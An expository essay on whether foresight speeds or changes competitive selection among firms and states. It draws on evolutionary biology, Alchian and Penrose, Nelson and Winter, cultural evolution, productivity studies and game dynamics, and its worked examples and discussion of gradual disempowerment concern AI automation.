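# How people, firms and states change strategy when they foresee competitive pressure

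## The question: what changes when competitors can see selection coming

Competition changes a population partly by replacement. Firms that earn more expand, strong states absorb weak ones, and the winners' methods eventually become the usual ones. Plants and animals go through a similar process without knowing it, but people, firms and states often foresee the pressure and can change strategy before it arrives.

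The owner of an accounting firm with thirty employees might like working with people and prefer not to hand the whole business to AI, yet expect rivals to automate nearly everything within a few years and undercut her while she pays thirty salaries. No such rival exists in her town yet, but she has to decide now whether to renew the office lease and hire two trainees, and her forecast affects both decisions. Some executives reason this way in public. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block. When he cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

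### Selection without foresight

Selection is change in a population that happens because some members grow or survive more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 summary of Darwin's version, which has three principles: individuals within a species differ (variation); offspring resemble their parents, on average, more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance); and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection). Darwin used wolves as an example. Long-legged wolves catch more prey and leave more cubs, which also have long legs, so over many generations long legs spread through the population.

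Philosophers have found exceptions to these principles. A variant that leaves no more offspring than the others but reproduces twice as fast will still spread. A population can also satisfy all three principles without changing, if selection favors a stable mix. And changes accumulate only if the parents with many offspring are also the ones whose offspring resemble them.

The principles don't require useful variants to appear when a population needs them. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether they do, using the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. A few bacteria survive the virus and pass their resistance on. Either contact with the virus causes the resistance, or some cells had already mutated and the virus only killed the rest.

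Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, explain how counting the survivors distinguishes the two explanations. If contact with the virus provokes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, and separate cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arises by accident during growth, the numbers should vary enormously, because a mutation at the start of ten doublings leaves up to 1,024 resistant cells and one after the eighth doubling leaves only 4. The variance ranged from 40.8 to 3,498 among small separate cultures, but only from 3.8 to 27 among repeated samples from a single large culture, so the mutations had come before the virus. Joshua and Esther Lederberg later isolated antibiotic-resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the antibiotic, and a Macmillan biology textbook uses their experiment to teach the same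 point.

Mutation depends partly on circumstances. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg (2019), in *What is mutation?*, review evidence that starving *E. coli* switch to an error-prone way of repairing broken DNA. This raises their mutation rate under stress, and the new mutations cluster near the breaks. Biologists don't yet know whether evolution has steered these mutations toward genes where they would help. Even so, producing more random mutations under stress is not foresight. About half of bacteria also carry CRISPR-Cas, a defense that can acquire resistance from an encounter with a virus. Biologists dispute whether to call this Lamarckian, but it too responds to a virus that has already arrived.

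Unlike bacteria, the accountant can produce directed variation, which is new behavior designed to meet an expected need.

### Principals and what they can see

A principal is the person, firm or state whose goals an agent acts on, whether the agent is an employee or an AI system. The accountant is a principal. Her goals are what she ultimately wants, which is a decent income and a workplace with people in it, and her strategy is what she does to get them. Owners with different goals can choose the same strategy. One who cares only about money and one who wants to endow a hospital might both automate everything. The accountant might also change her strategy without changing her goals, by automating half her firm to save the other half. Clients who pick the cheaper firm respond to its price, whatever its owner values.

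Given a set of rivals, some course of action will most increase a principal's share of resources, whatever the principal values. This is the growth-maximizing strategy. A population can move toward it through selection, as principals who do something else shrink or go under. It can also move by adaptation, when the same principals stay in business and change what they do. Adaptation can be much quicker, but its speed and direction depend on what principals are able to see. Four grades of foresight are worth keeping apart:

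- Blind trial. The owner changes something for reasons unconnected to its prospects, and the change lasts if the firm does. Mutation works like this.
- Copying. She looks for firms that are doing well and does what they do. She need not understand why it works, but somebody has to have succeeded first.
- Best reply to the present. She works out what would pay most against what her rivals are doing today. With no automated rival in town, she may well keep her staff.
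- Best reply to the expected future. She works out what would pay most against the course her rivals will take over the life of the lease. A competitor that does not exist yet can now change her decision.

An owner's best choice depends on what other owners choose, and they may be looking ahead too, so better foresight alone does not determine what she will do.

### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by making a particular choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find this structure in automation. A firm that hands a task to AI keeps the whole saving, *s*. The worker who did the task has less to spend, so the industry loses *ℓ* in sales. That loss is split among *N* equal firms, so each bears only *ℓ*/*N*. A single firm therefore profits from automating when *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*,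 but universal automation lowers every firm's profit when *s* is less than *ℓ*. Both conditions hold when *s* is between *ℓ*/*N* and *ℓ*.

Suppose there are two firms with one task each, *s* is 3, *ℓ* is 4, and each firm earns 10 if neither automates. The owner's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Rival keeps staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps staff | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| Owner automates | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

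An owner who automates alone saves 3 and loses 2 in sales, while her rival just loses 2. If both automate, each saves 3 and loses 4. Keeping staff is a dominated strategy, meaning that an alternative, in this case automating, pays more whatever the rival does. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, is for both to automate. An owner who predicts her rival perfectly will still automate, and neither has a reason to keep an unenforced promise not to. The problem gets worse with more competitors because each bears a smaller share of the sales lost to its own automation, whereas a monopolist would bear the whole loss and hold back.

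The result depends on laid-off workers not recovering their full income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much. The firms in this model also choose only once, whereas players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by rewarding and punishing past behavior.

In a coordination game each player wants to match what the others do, so there can be more than one Nash equilibrium. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach this result from much the same chain of layoffs and lost sales by looking more closely at costs. A human team is a fixed expense, but it lets a firm keep more of each dollar it takes in. AI that replaces the team costs money only when the firm uses it. So a team pays for itself only when the market is busy, which depends on how many other firms still pay salaries.

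Say that a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and has a payroll of 30. A fully automated firm keeps 50 cents and has no payroll. Each firm's sales are 110 if all the others keep their teams and 90 if all the others automate. The profit of one firm among many is then:

| | All others keep teams | All others automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | 58 | 42 |
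| Firm automates | 55 | 45 |

Neither strategy is dominated. Everyone keeping their teams is an equilibrium, and so is everyone automating, although every firm then earns 13 less. An agreement to keep teams would need no enforcement once owners believed the others would comply, because a firm that broke it would earn 55 instead of 58.

In this model, the outcome depends on whether owners respond only to current profit or also to the profit they expect later. With the figures above, the break-even point is a market in which half the firms still have teams. If owners look only at current profit, firms rebuild their teams when the market starts above that point, and teams disappear when it starts below. If owners look ahead, discount future profit at 5 percent a year, and can reorganize at no cost every five years on average, Banerjee and Wang's formulas imply that either outcome is possible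 from any starting point between 10 and 90 percent. Switching costs narrow that range. Within it, owners' expectations are self-fulfilling, because owners who expect the market to shrink automate and those who expect it to recover rebuild their teams.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through competitive pressure, even if no AI system seeks power. They say these institutions serve people tolerably well because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on human work may matter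 more. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of how a government behaves when it needs its citizens less.

People choose the replacement at each step. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human planners falls behind its rivals. Those who go along eventually replace those who resist. Expectations can speed this up. Once people believe AI will take over some kind of work, firms and workers stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment," and the accountant will be doing it if she decides against the trainees. One institution cannot easily rescue another, either. If the state taxes AI profits to support people without wages, those people come to depend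 on the state, but the state no longer depends on them.

The paper describes incentives but does not measure their strength. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that the few people running the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they lost power if truthful AI advisers warned them.

That doubt assumes AI systems that work faithfully for their principals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined this property narrowly on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said an AI system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants. Intent alignment would rule out an AI whose goals conflict with people's, such as one that tries to fill the future with paperclips. The accountant could trust that her AI adviser was trying to help her, though it might still be mistaken.

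Intent alignment would not change the payoffs in either table. If the accountant faces the prisoner's dilemma once and asks a faithful adviser how to earn the most, the adviser should tell her to automate. Her rival's adviser gives the same answer, and both owners end up with 9 when they could have had 10. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society's institutions can likewise drift away from human interests even while every AI system does what its instructions specify. Intent alignment also leaves open whose wishes the AI serves and whether those principals want to hold back.

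### Two answers

One view is that foresight speeds convergence on growth-maximizing strategies. Under blind selection, the winning strategy spreads only as the losers fail. Principals who look ahead adopt the strategy they expect to win before it beats them. Even those who dislike it do this, because they would rather survive on bad terms than disappear. Restraint, or giving up a competitive gain for another goal, gets harder as everyone gets better at estimating the competitive disadvantage it brings. The accountant then automates this year instead of in five years, even though she likes having human colleagues.

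The opposing view is that foresight lets principals opt out of a contest together. Unlike genes, owners and governments can negotiate, and if they all see that a contest will leave them worse off, they have a shared reason to change its rules by contract, law or treaty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for leaving this out. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke political mobilization and open conflict, changing the course of events before the technology arrives. Jedlička offers the historical cases behind this argument only as analogies.

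Much of the disagreement depends on whether smarter competitors are better at making deals. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* made this point in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and was unsure of the answer. The comment imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that serves it faithfully. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might start a new race to be the first to commit to a position they cannot abandon, while the states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated settlement for fear that it would hurt them later.

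## Purposeful and blind change in theories of firms and cultures

Economists have argued since 1950 about whether a theory of competition needs to assume that people look ahead. Some hold that profitable firms survive and the rest fail whatever their owners intended, so foresight is a detail that can be added to the theory later. Others reply that nothing happens in a firm until somebody decides on it. Scholars of culture later had a similar argument about inventions and customs.

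### Alchian's travelers

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian objected to the assumption in textbooks of the time that firms maximize profit. He argued that nobody can follow that rule when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. One plan may offer a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of heavy losses. An owner can prefer one of the plans, but she cannot know which will earn more.

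Alchian therefore looked at what happens to firms after they act. Those that make a profit survive, whatever their owners' reasons for acting, and those that lose money disappear. A firm needs only to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

Alchian imagined people with no foresight to show how much this test can do alone. Thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with good judgment. If the gas supply moves to another road, some of the stranded cars start up again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course. Alchian said that in such cases the environment adopts, or selects, the survivors, whereas we tend to assume that they adapted to it.

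An economist who knows which roads have gas stations can predict where the traffic will be without knowing anything about the drivers. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor will have lower costs than the others and be more likely to survive, so the average firm will still come to use less labor. Alchian warned economists not to conclude that firms changed just because the survivors fit a new environment. He called this mistake "Lysenkoism," after the Soviet agronomist who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings.

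A company's long life isn't evidence of foresight either, since a few companies in a large group could last that long by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A century-old company might owe its age to skill, but nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started when it did.

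Alchian then added purposeful behavior to his model. Owners who cannot calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and many business conventions, such as standard markups, began this way. People who copy badly sometimes stumble on an improvement, which others then copy. Owners also experiment, but Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best position. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, owners cannot compare this year's result with last year's and learn only whether the firm has survived.

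A market that works this way can leave mediocre firms in place, because a firm needs only a profit to survive, not the largest possible one. *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023), a student conference paper, models two firms that choose their inputs and products at random. A firm that loses money is replaced by another that also chooses at random, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice forever. Both firms end up at maximum profit only 16 percent of the time. The model leaves out any better rival that might enter and undercut them, so it probably overstates how easily mediocre firms survive. Alchian had not promised the best outcome, and thought economists who did might be claiming too much.

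Sidney Winter raised a more damaging problem in his 1964 dissertation. According to Garcia Gojon, Winter complained that Alchian had not distinguished actions from the rules that produce them. This matters because selection can build on a good choice only if the firm keeps making it. A firm that prices well by luck this year may grow, but if it also picks next year's prices at random, its growth won't spread good pricing.

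### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked Alchian's argument in 1952. Klein's *George Gilder on the Evolutionary Metaphor* (2006) quotes her central point, that nobody can explain how a firm reached its size except through the decisions people made. The people who run a firm intend its growth, but we have no reason to think an organism intends its own. Liberty Matters' *The Centrality of Human Purposiveness* (2017) reproduces a passage in which she wrote that economists drew from biology only "the non-motivated behavior of organisms," or cases where motivation makes no difference. In her view, treating an innovation as a chance mutation left it unexplained.

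Penrose added that people alter the environment that selects them. In Alchian's example, only outside events can change where the gas is. A real owner can advertise, lobby for a license requirement, or open a gas station on her own road. Later writers on strategy developed the idea. Luksha (2008) took "niche construction," the biological term for the ways organisms remake their surroundings, and applied it to entrepreneurs who modify the threats and opportunities they face. *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance* defines "shaping" as changing the link between choices and payoffs for every firm in a market, including rivals. Someone who foresees competitive pressure may therefore be able to change the conditions that create it instead of adapting to them, a use of foresight that Alchian's account leaves out.

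Edith Penrose's objection to biological analogies in economics was partly political. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* describes her worry that talk of natural selection made the growth of big business seem inevitable and drew attention away from public policy. Levallois connects this worry with Penrose's New Deal background and her work for the legal defense of a colleague whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of spying, but does not argue that her politics produced her economics.

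Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008), he said that an early draft had contained no biology and that he added it because readers thought it would help. He also denied that an economist who knows the conditions for survival must know how to get rich. An economist can know that low-cost firms will last without knowing how to run one. Penrose replied by quoting Alchian's own claim that the approach embodied the principles of biological evolution. She also asked why, if firms act at random, anyone should expect the intense competition his argument required.

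Alchian seems to have been right about the biology. His reasoning concerns the statistics of a population, and Levallois traces much of it to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following each molecule. In a comment on Klein's post, the economist Nicolai Foss made the related point that an evolutionary theory of an industry has to assert only that some firms grow faster than others, which is compatible with Penrose's own account of managers who pursue growth. But this doesn't answer Penrose's point about the environment. If firms can move the gas stations, an economist who knows where the stations are today may predict the wrong traffic. Penrose later softened toward evolutionary economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

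### Routines and search

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) added the persistence that Alchian's random firms lacked. Their firms have routines, which are regular ways of setting prices, hiring, ordering stock, deciding how much to spend on research and so on. Much of a routine is know-how that nobody has written down. Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes. Firms mostly keep their routines, so when a firm grows, its routines become more common in the industry.

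Firms can also change their routines, through what Nelson and Winter called search. In their simulation of economic growth, a firm that earned at least 16 percent on its capital kept its production technique. A firm that earned less looked for another, either by exploring techniques close to its own or by examining what rivals used. It switched only if the new technique would earn a higher return at current wages. Profitable firms meanwhile expanded. The model therefore includes both adaptation and selection, but its firms have little foresight. They search only after their returns fall short, and they judge techniques by current wages instead of expected ones.

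Nelson and Winter described their theory as "unabashedly Lamarckian" because firms pass on traits they acquire and new variants appear in response to adversity. Luria and Delbrück's bacteria, by contrast, became resistant through mutations that arose before they were exposed to the virus.

### What "Lamarckian" means

Many economists and organization theorists used the same label. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, argued that it confuses more than it explains. Following the philosopher John Wilkins, they separated three meanings:

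- Organisms inherit characteristics that their parents acquired during life.
- Evolution tends toward greater complexity.
- Will, choice and anticipation play a part in evolution.

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck promoted the idea that acquired characteristics are inherited, but he put no special emphasis on will. That emphasis came from a hostile critic, Georges Cuvier. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that people anticipate and choose; their dispute is over inheritance. They note that many animals also pursue goals, and that Darwin's theory can accommodate this as long as intentions themselves have causes.

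In biology, the genotype is an organism's set of inherited instructions, and the phenotype is the organism that develops from them in a particular environment. In Lamarckian inheritance, a change in the phenotype alters the genotype, which then passes to the offspring. If giraffes evolved this way, a mother that stretched her neck would change her own instructions for growing a neck. Her calf would still start life with a neck small enough to fit in the womb, but it would inherit the changed instructions and grow a longer neck as it developed.

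Hodgson and Knudsen say that nobody can tell inheritance from contagion without distinguishing an instruction from its result. People who catch a cold acquire something and pass it on, but no biologist calls colds Lamarckian. Laughter can spread around a room without anyone acquiring the ability to laugh, but a fashion in clothes may change what people are inclined to wear next year. So anyone who calls the spread of a business practice Lamarckian should be able to say which part of the firm is the instruction and which part is the result.

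Hodgson and Knudsen find another difficulty when they treat routines as the instructions. Suppose the accountant improvises a faster way to check invoices, and a rival sees and copies it. For the process to count as Lamarckian, her improvisation must first become part of her own firm's routine. But the rival copies what it sees, and would have copied the improvisation even if she had done it only once. The step that makes the process Lamarckian therefore has no effect on what the rival learns.

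This argument works better for copying between rivals than for growth within a firm. When a restaurant chain rewrites its operating manual after a bad year and uses it to open a new branch, the case comes closer to the strict definition, because the branch receives instructions that experience has changed. Hodgson and Knudsen would answer that copying a manual transmits instructions, not acquired characteristics. That may be true, but without the bad year the branch would have received different instructions.

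Nelson replied in 2007. In a passage that Levallois quotes, he recommended starting with "the actual processes that seem to be at work" and building a theory around them, instead of fitting economic facts to a theory from biology. Hodgson and Knudsen answered that it was sounder to begin with a general theory and draw testable hypotheses from it.

The dispute over the word "Lamarckian" is about terminology. Both sides accept that people anticipate, that firms change their routines and that practices spread, and Nelson and Winter's model would give the same results under another name. Researchers do disagree about mechanism, starting with whether established firms change much at all. Some organization theorists think routines are very hard to alter, so industries change mainly because new firms replace old ones. How well a firm can copy a practice also depends on what it receives. A firm that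 gets a rival's manual and trained staff may reproduce the practice well, while one that sees only the rival's prices has to guess at the rest.

### Guided variation and selection

Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a biologist, set out the difference in mechanism mathematically in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They used the term "guided variation" for a process in which people pick up a behavior from others, improve it by their own learning, and pass on the improved version. Let *H* be the behavior that learning favors, and let *a* be the fraction of the distance to *H* that a person covers in each round. The average behavior in the population then changes by

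*a*(*H* − mean).

Under selection, in the simplest case, the average changes by

*b* × variance,

where *b* measures how much faster someone grows for each extra unit of the trait. The variance measures how much members of the population differ from one another.

Suppose every accounting firm in a region automates 10 percent of its work, and the most profitable level is 60 percent. The variance is zero, so no firm can gain ground on the others through automation, and selection leaves the average unchanged. If owners see the advantage of 60 percent and close a fifth of the gap each year (*a* = 0.2), the average rises to 20 percent after one year and 28 percent after two. The gap shrinks to 0.8 of its size each year, so after ten years 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the original gap remains. The firms then automate nearly 55 percent of their work, although none has failed or grown at another's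 expense.

Selection can act if the firms differ at the start. Suppose half automate 10 percent of their work, half automate 60 percent, and the more automated firms grow 10 percent faster each year. The average, weighted by size, rises from 35 percent to about 46 percent after ten years. If instead the firms keep their relative sizes and the owners learn at the same rate as before, it reaches about 57 percent. Selection could be faster than learning if the growth advantage were larger or learning were slower. Selection slows as the more automated firms come to dominate, because less variety remains for it to act on. Guided variation doesn't depend on that variety, but it requires people to have some idea where *H* is.

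*H* depends on human goals and judgment, which are shaped by both genes and culture. Learning may favor what is pleasant or easy over what makes a firm grow. For example, an owner who likes having colleagues may aim for 30 percent. If owners do this, guided variation pulls the average toward 30 while selection pushes it toward 60, and the population can settle somewhere in between.

### How good foresight has to be

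In *Foresight in Cultural Evolution* (2008), Alex Mesoudi argued that human foresight does not rule out a Darwinian account of culture. Critics who think it does are, in his view, confusing foresight with clairvoyance. If inventors knew in advance which ideas would succeed, they would produce only successes, and there would be no failures for selection to eliminate. But people's foresight consists of guesses based on experience. These guesses differ and many are wrong, so selection still has plenty of variety to act on.

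Mesoudi gives evidence that the guesses are often poor. Thomas Edison, who invented the phonograph in 1877, promoted it mainly as a machine for office dictation and was slow to accept that people wanted it for music. Other discoveries owe much to chance, as when Alexander Fleming noticed that mold on a neglected dish had killed the bacteria around it. Such cases refute the idea that inventors can see where their work is going. But we can't use them to estimate how often inventors are right, because people remember spectacular misjudgments better than ordinary successes.

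Foresight does not have to be very good to matter. Suppose each firm takes one step a year, toward the most profitable practice with probability *p* and away from it otherwise. The average firm then moves 2*p* − 1 steps a year toward that practice, which is zero if *p* is one half, as with blind trial. Now suppose the variance among firms is one squared step, and a firm that is one step better grows 2 percent faster. Selection alone then moves the average by about 0.02 steps a year, as much as if owners guessed right 51 percent of the time. If a one-step advantage made firms grow 20 percent faster, owners would need to be right 60 percent of the time to match selection.

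That calculation assumes that a wrong step loses only as much as a right step gains, but the loss is often much larger. An owner who gains 1 when she is right and loses 3 when she is wrong should act on her forecasts only if they are right more than 75 percent of the time. The accountant may be in this position if she cannot rehire experienced staff after letting them go.

It also matters whether owners make the same mistakes. If they guess independently, some will be right and selection can favor their firms, but if they all rely on the same consultant or newspaper, they will all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the owners of the identical firms that automate 10 percent of their work all believe the best level is 90 percent, when it is actually 60. With *a* at 0.2, the average passes 60 in the fifth year and reaches 81 in the tenth. Even this badly biased forecast has done some good, since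 81 is closer to the best level than 10 was. But because the firms are still identical, selection cannot pull them back toward 60, and they will return only if someone doubts the forecast.

Foresight matters more when the most profitable level keeps changing. If it rises by one point a year, owners who respond only to the current level, closing a fifth of the gap after each rise, eventually stay four points behind. Owners who expect the rise can aim ahead and avoid this lag, if they are roughly right about its direction and speed.

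### Measuring adaptation and replacement

Economists can estimate how much of an industry's progress comes from firms that improve and how much comes from better firms displacing worse ones. They start from the industry's average productivity, weighted by each firm's share of activity. Suppose two firms have equal shares and productivities of 100 and 120, so the average is 110. The weaker firm then improves to 110, while the stronger one stays at 120 and increases its share to 60 percent, which raises the average to 116. The weaker firm's improvement adds 5 points at the original shares, and the shift in shares adds 2 at the original productivities. The interaction between the two changes subtracts 1, because the firm that improved also lost share.

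Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan made this calculation for American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). They measured productivity as output relative to labor, capital and materials together. Their results depend on whether the calculation uses each plant's share at the start of the period or its average share over the period:

| Source of productivity growth | Starting shares | Average shares |
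|---|---|---|
| Surviving plants became more productive | 48% | 65% |
| Activity shifted between surviving plants | −8% | 10% |
| Plants improved and gained share together | 34% | none |
| New plants replaced closing ones | 26% | 25% |

Under both methods, improvement inside surviving plants is the largest single source, and entry and exit account for about a quarter. The 34 percent is hard to assign because it comes from plants that both adapted and grew. The averaging method removes this problem only by splitting that portion between the first two rows.

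In retail, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that new stores replacing much less productive ones accounted for virtually all the growth in output per worker in the United States during the 1990s. Much of this replacement happened within the same companies, as chains closed some stores and opened others. A chain that replaces its own old stores is adapting, even though the change counts as replacement in store-level data. Anyone who claims that selection drives an industry therefore needs to specify what is being selected, such as stores or whole companies.

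Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, studied private nonfarm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, which contributed more by improving their own products than by taking over other firms' markets. They inferred these improvements from the pattern of job gains and losses rather than observing them directly, since frequent takeovers of rivals' markets should produce more extreme changes in firms' employment than the data contain. The conclusion depends on that model, but it is consistent with the manufacturing figures, which also indicate a large role for adaptation.

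None of these studies measures foresight. They group together plant managers who improved by luck, copied a competitor or prepared for a market that did not yet exist. Foresight can also be recorded as the replacement of one firm by another. If the accountant closed her firm and opened an automated one, a statistician would record one exit and one entry, even though she had foreseen the change and adapted to it.

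## How foresight alters the speed and the outcome of competition in game models

Game theorists can isolate the effect of foresight because they decide what the players in a model know. In their models, deliberate choice usually changes a population much faster than selection does. Foresight can also change the outcome, leading to restraint or to all-out competition depending on the payoffs.

### Three models of change

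Imagine a large population of principals who each follow strategy A or strategy B, and let *x* be the share following A. Under replicator dynamics, that share grows in proportion to how far A's payoff exceeds the average:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (payoff of A − average payoff).

Players in replicator dynamics don't need to know anything. Their payoffs are growth rates, as when profitable firms expand and the rest shrink. Imitation can lead to the same dynamics. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) describes players who each look at one randomly chosen neighbor and, if that neighbor did better, copy it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, this rule amounts to replicator dynamics. These players need to see one other player's payoff, but they don't need to know why it was higher.

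Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced best-response dynamics in 1991. Principals get chances to revise their strategy at random times, on average *r* times a year, and each time they choose what pays most against the current population:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* × (BR − *x*),

where BR is 1 if A pays more at the moment and 0 if B does. These principals have to know the payoffs and the current value of *x*. They act as if *x* will stay the same, even though their own choices are changing it.

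Perfect-foresight dynamics come from Matsui and Matsuyama (1991), in *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, which appeared in a journal in 1995. The equation for *x* is the same, but BR now depends on the future. A principal who revises today keeps her choice until her next chance, and she discounts later payoffs at a rate of *d* a year. She therefore chooses the strategy with the higher value of

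*V* = (*r* + *d*) ∫ e^(−(*r* + *d*)*τ*) × (payoff *τ* years from now) d*τ*,

where the integral runs from now to the indefinite future. This is a weighted average of the payoffs she expects. The weights shrink at the rate *r* + *d* because a distant payoff is worth less to her and because she may have changed strategy by then. She has to know the payoffs, how often others revise, and what they will choose. The forecast must also be correct, which means that the path everyone expects has to be the one their choices produce.

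Matsui and Oyama (2002) point out in *Rationalizable Foresight Dynamics* that very impatient principals give nearly all the weight to the present, so perfect foresight comes close to best response.

### Speed

Suppose A is the growth-maximizing strategy, B is restraint, and A's payoff is always higher by *s*. Under replicator dynamics, A exceeds the average by *s*(1 − *x*), so

d*x*/d*t* = *s x*(1 − *x*).

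The ratio of A's share to B's share then grows at the rate *s*. For A to go from 1 percent to 99 percent, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, which takes 2 ln(99)/*s* years. If *s* is 0.05 a year, that is about 184 years.

Under best-response dynamics, everyone who revises chooses A, so B's share shrinks at the rate *r*. It falls from 99 percent to 1 percent in ln(99)/*r* years. If principals revise every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), this takes about 9 years, however small *s* is:

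| A's advantage per year (*s*) | Years under replicator dynamics | Years under best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 184 | 9.2 |
| 0.20 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The size of the advantage matters under selection because A spreads only through the growth of principals who already follow it. While A is rare, few principals follow it, and if *s* is small, they grow slowly. A principal who chooses her strategy needs to know only which one has the higher payoff, so she switches as readily for an advantage of 1 percent as for one of 20 percent.

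The starting point also matters much less when principals choose. If A starts with one principal in 10,000 instead of one in 100, selection at *s* = 0.05 takes another 92 years, while best response takes about another week. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth call best response "innovative" because it can introduce a strategy that nobody is using, which replicator dynamics cannot do.

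This comparison favors choice because it assumes that principals can detect any advantage, however small. Real owners might not notice a difference of 1 percent. Cimini's imitators adapt during their own lives, but they still spread A slowly if the payoff difference is small.

Perfect foresight does not speed up switching if A already has the higher payoff, because best responders already switch at every chance they get. It helps when A's advantage lies in the future. Suppose A's payoff will be 1 lower than B's until a known date and 1 higher after it. Shortsighted principals wait for the date. With *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, payoffs more than 1.26 years away make up over half the weight in *V*, so forward-looking principals start switching about fifteen months early. About 47 percent of them already follow A by the date.

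### Foresight cannot save a dominated strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint yields a lower payoff whatever others do. All three dynamics then end with everyone competing, except that selection cannot introduce competition if nobody competes at the start. Matsui and Oyama find that if one of two strategies dominates the other, the only stable state is one in which everyone follows the dominant strategy. As with the owners in the automation example, this holds even when principals look ahead and know that they will all end up worse off. The population is so large that one principal's choice doesn't affect anyone else's, so she gains nothing by holding back.

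A recent result seems to contradict this, but it depends on a rule that gives lower scores to strategies with higher payoffs. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) uses the replicator equation to describe an agent that plans its move against an opponent and weighs its strategies as a statistician weighs hypotheses. In one version, cooperation wins the prisoner's dilemma because the rule multiplies each payoff by the logarithm of a probability, which is negative. The same rule makes cooperation collapse in games where cooperating is the dominant strategy, and an owner who wants profit has no reason to plan this way.

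If contributing is sometimes a player's best choice, players who reason better can keep up contributions that would disappear if they copied each other. Cimini considers a game in which one contributor is enough to supply all her neighbors. She gives something up to contribute and they don't, so they always do better than she does. Imitators therefore copy only the free riders, and contributions fall to zero, even though anyone would then gain by contributing. Players who work out their best response notice this, and some of them go on contributing.

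### How expectations can move a population

In a coordination game, A yields a higher payoff than B only if the share of players following A exceeds some threshold *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and everyone follows B. Shortsighted principals will never switch, because B yields more today and nobody wants to move first. Staudigl notes that best responders who make no mistakes cannot leave such a convention.

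Matsui and Matsuyama asked whether principals who look ahead could leave. Suppose everyone expects each principal to switch to A at her first chance. A's share will then be 1 − e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. The first principal to switch does badly for a while, because almost everyone she meets still follows B, and does better later. With the weights from the formula for *V*, the average share of A that she faces is

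(*r* + *d*) ∫ e^(−(*r* + *d*)*t*) × (1 − e^(−*rt*)) d*t* = 1 − (*r* + *d*)/(2*r* + *d*) = 1/(2 + *d*/*r*).

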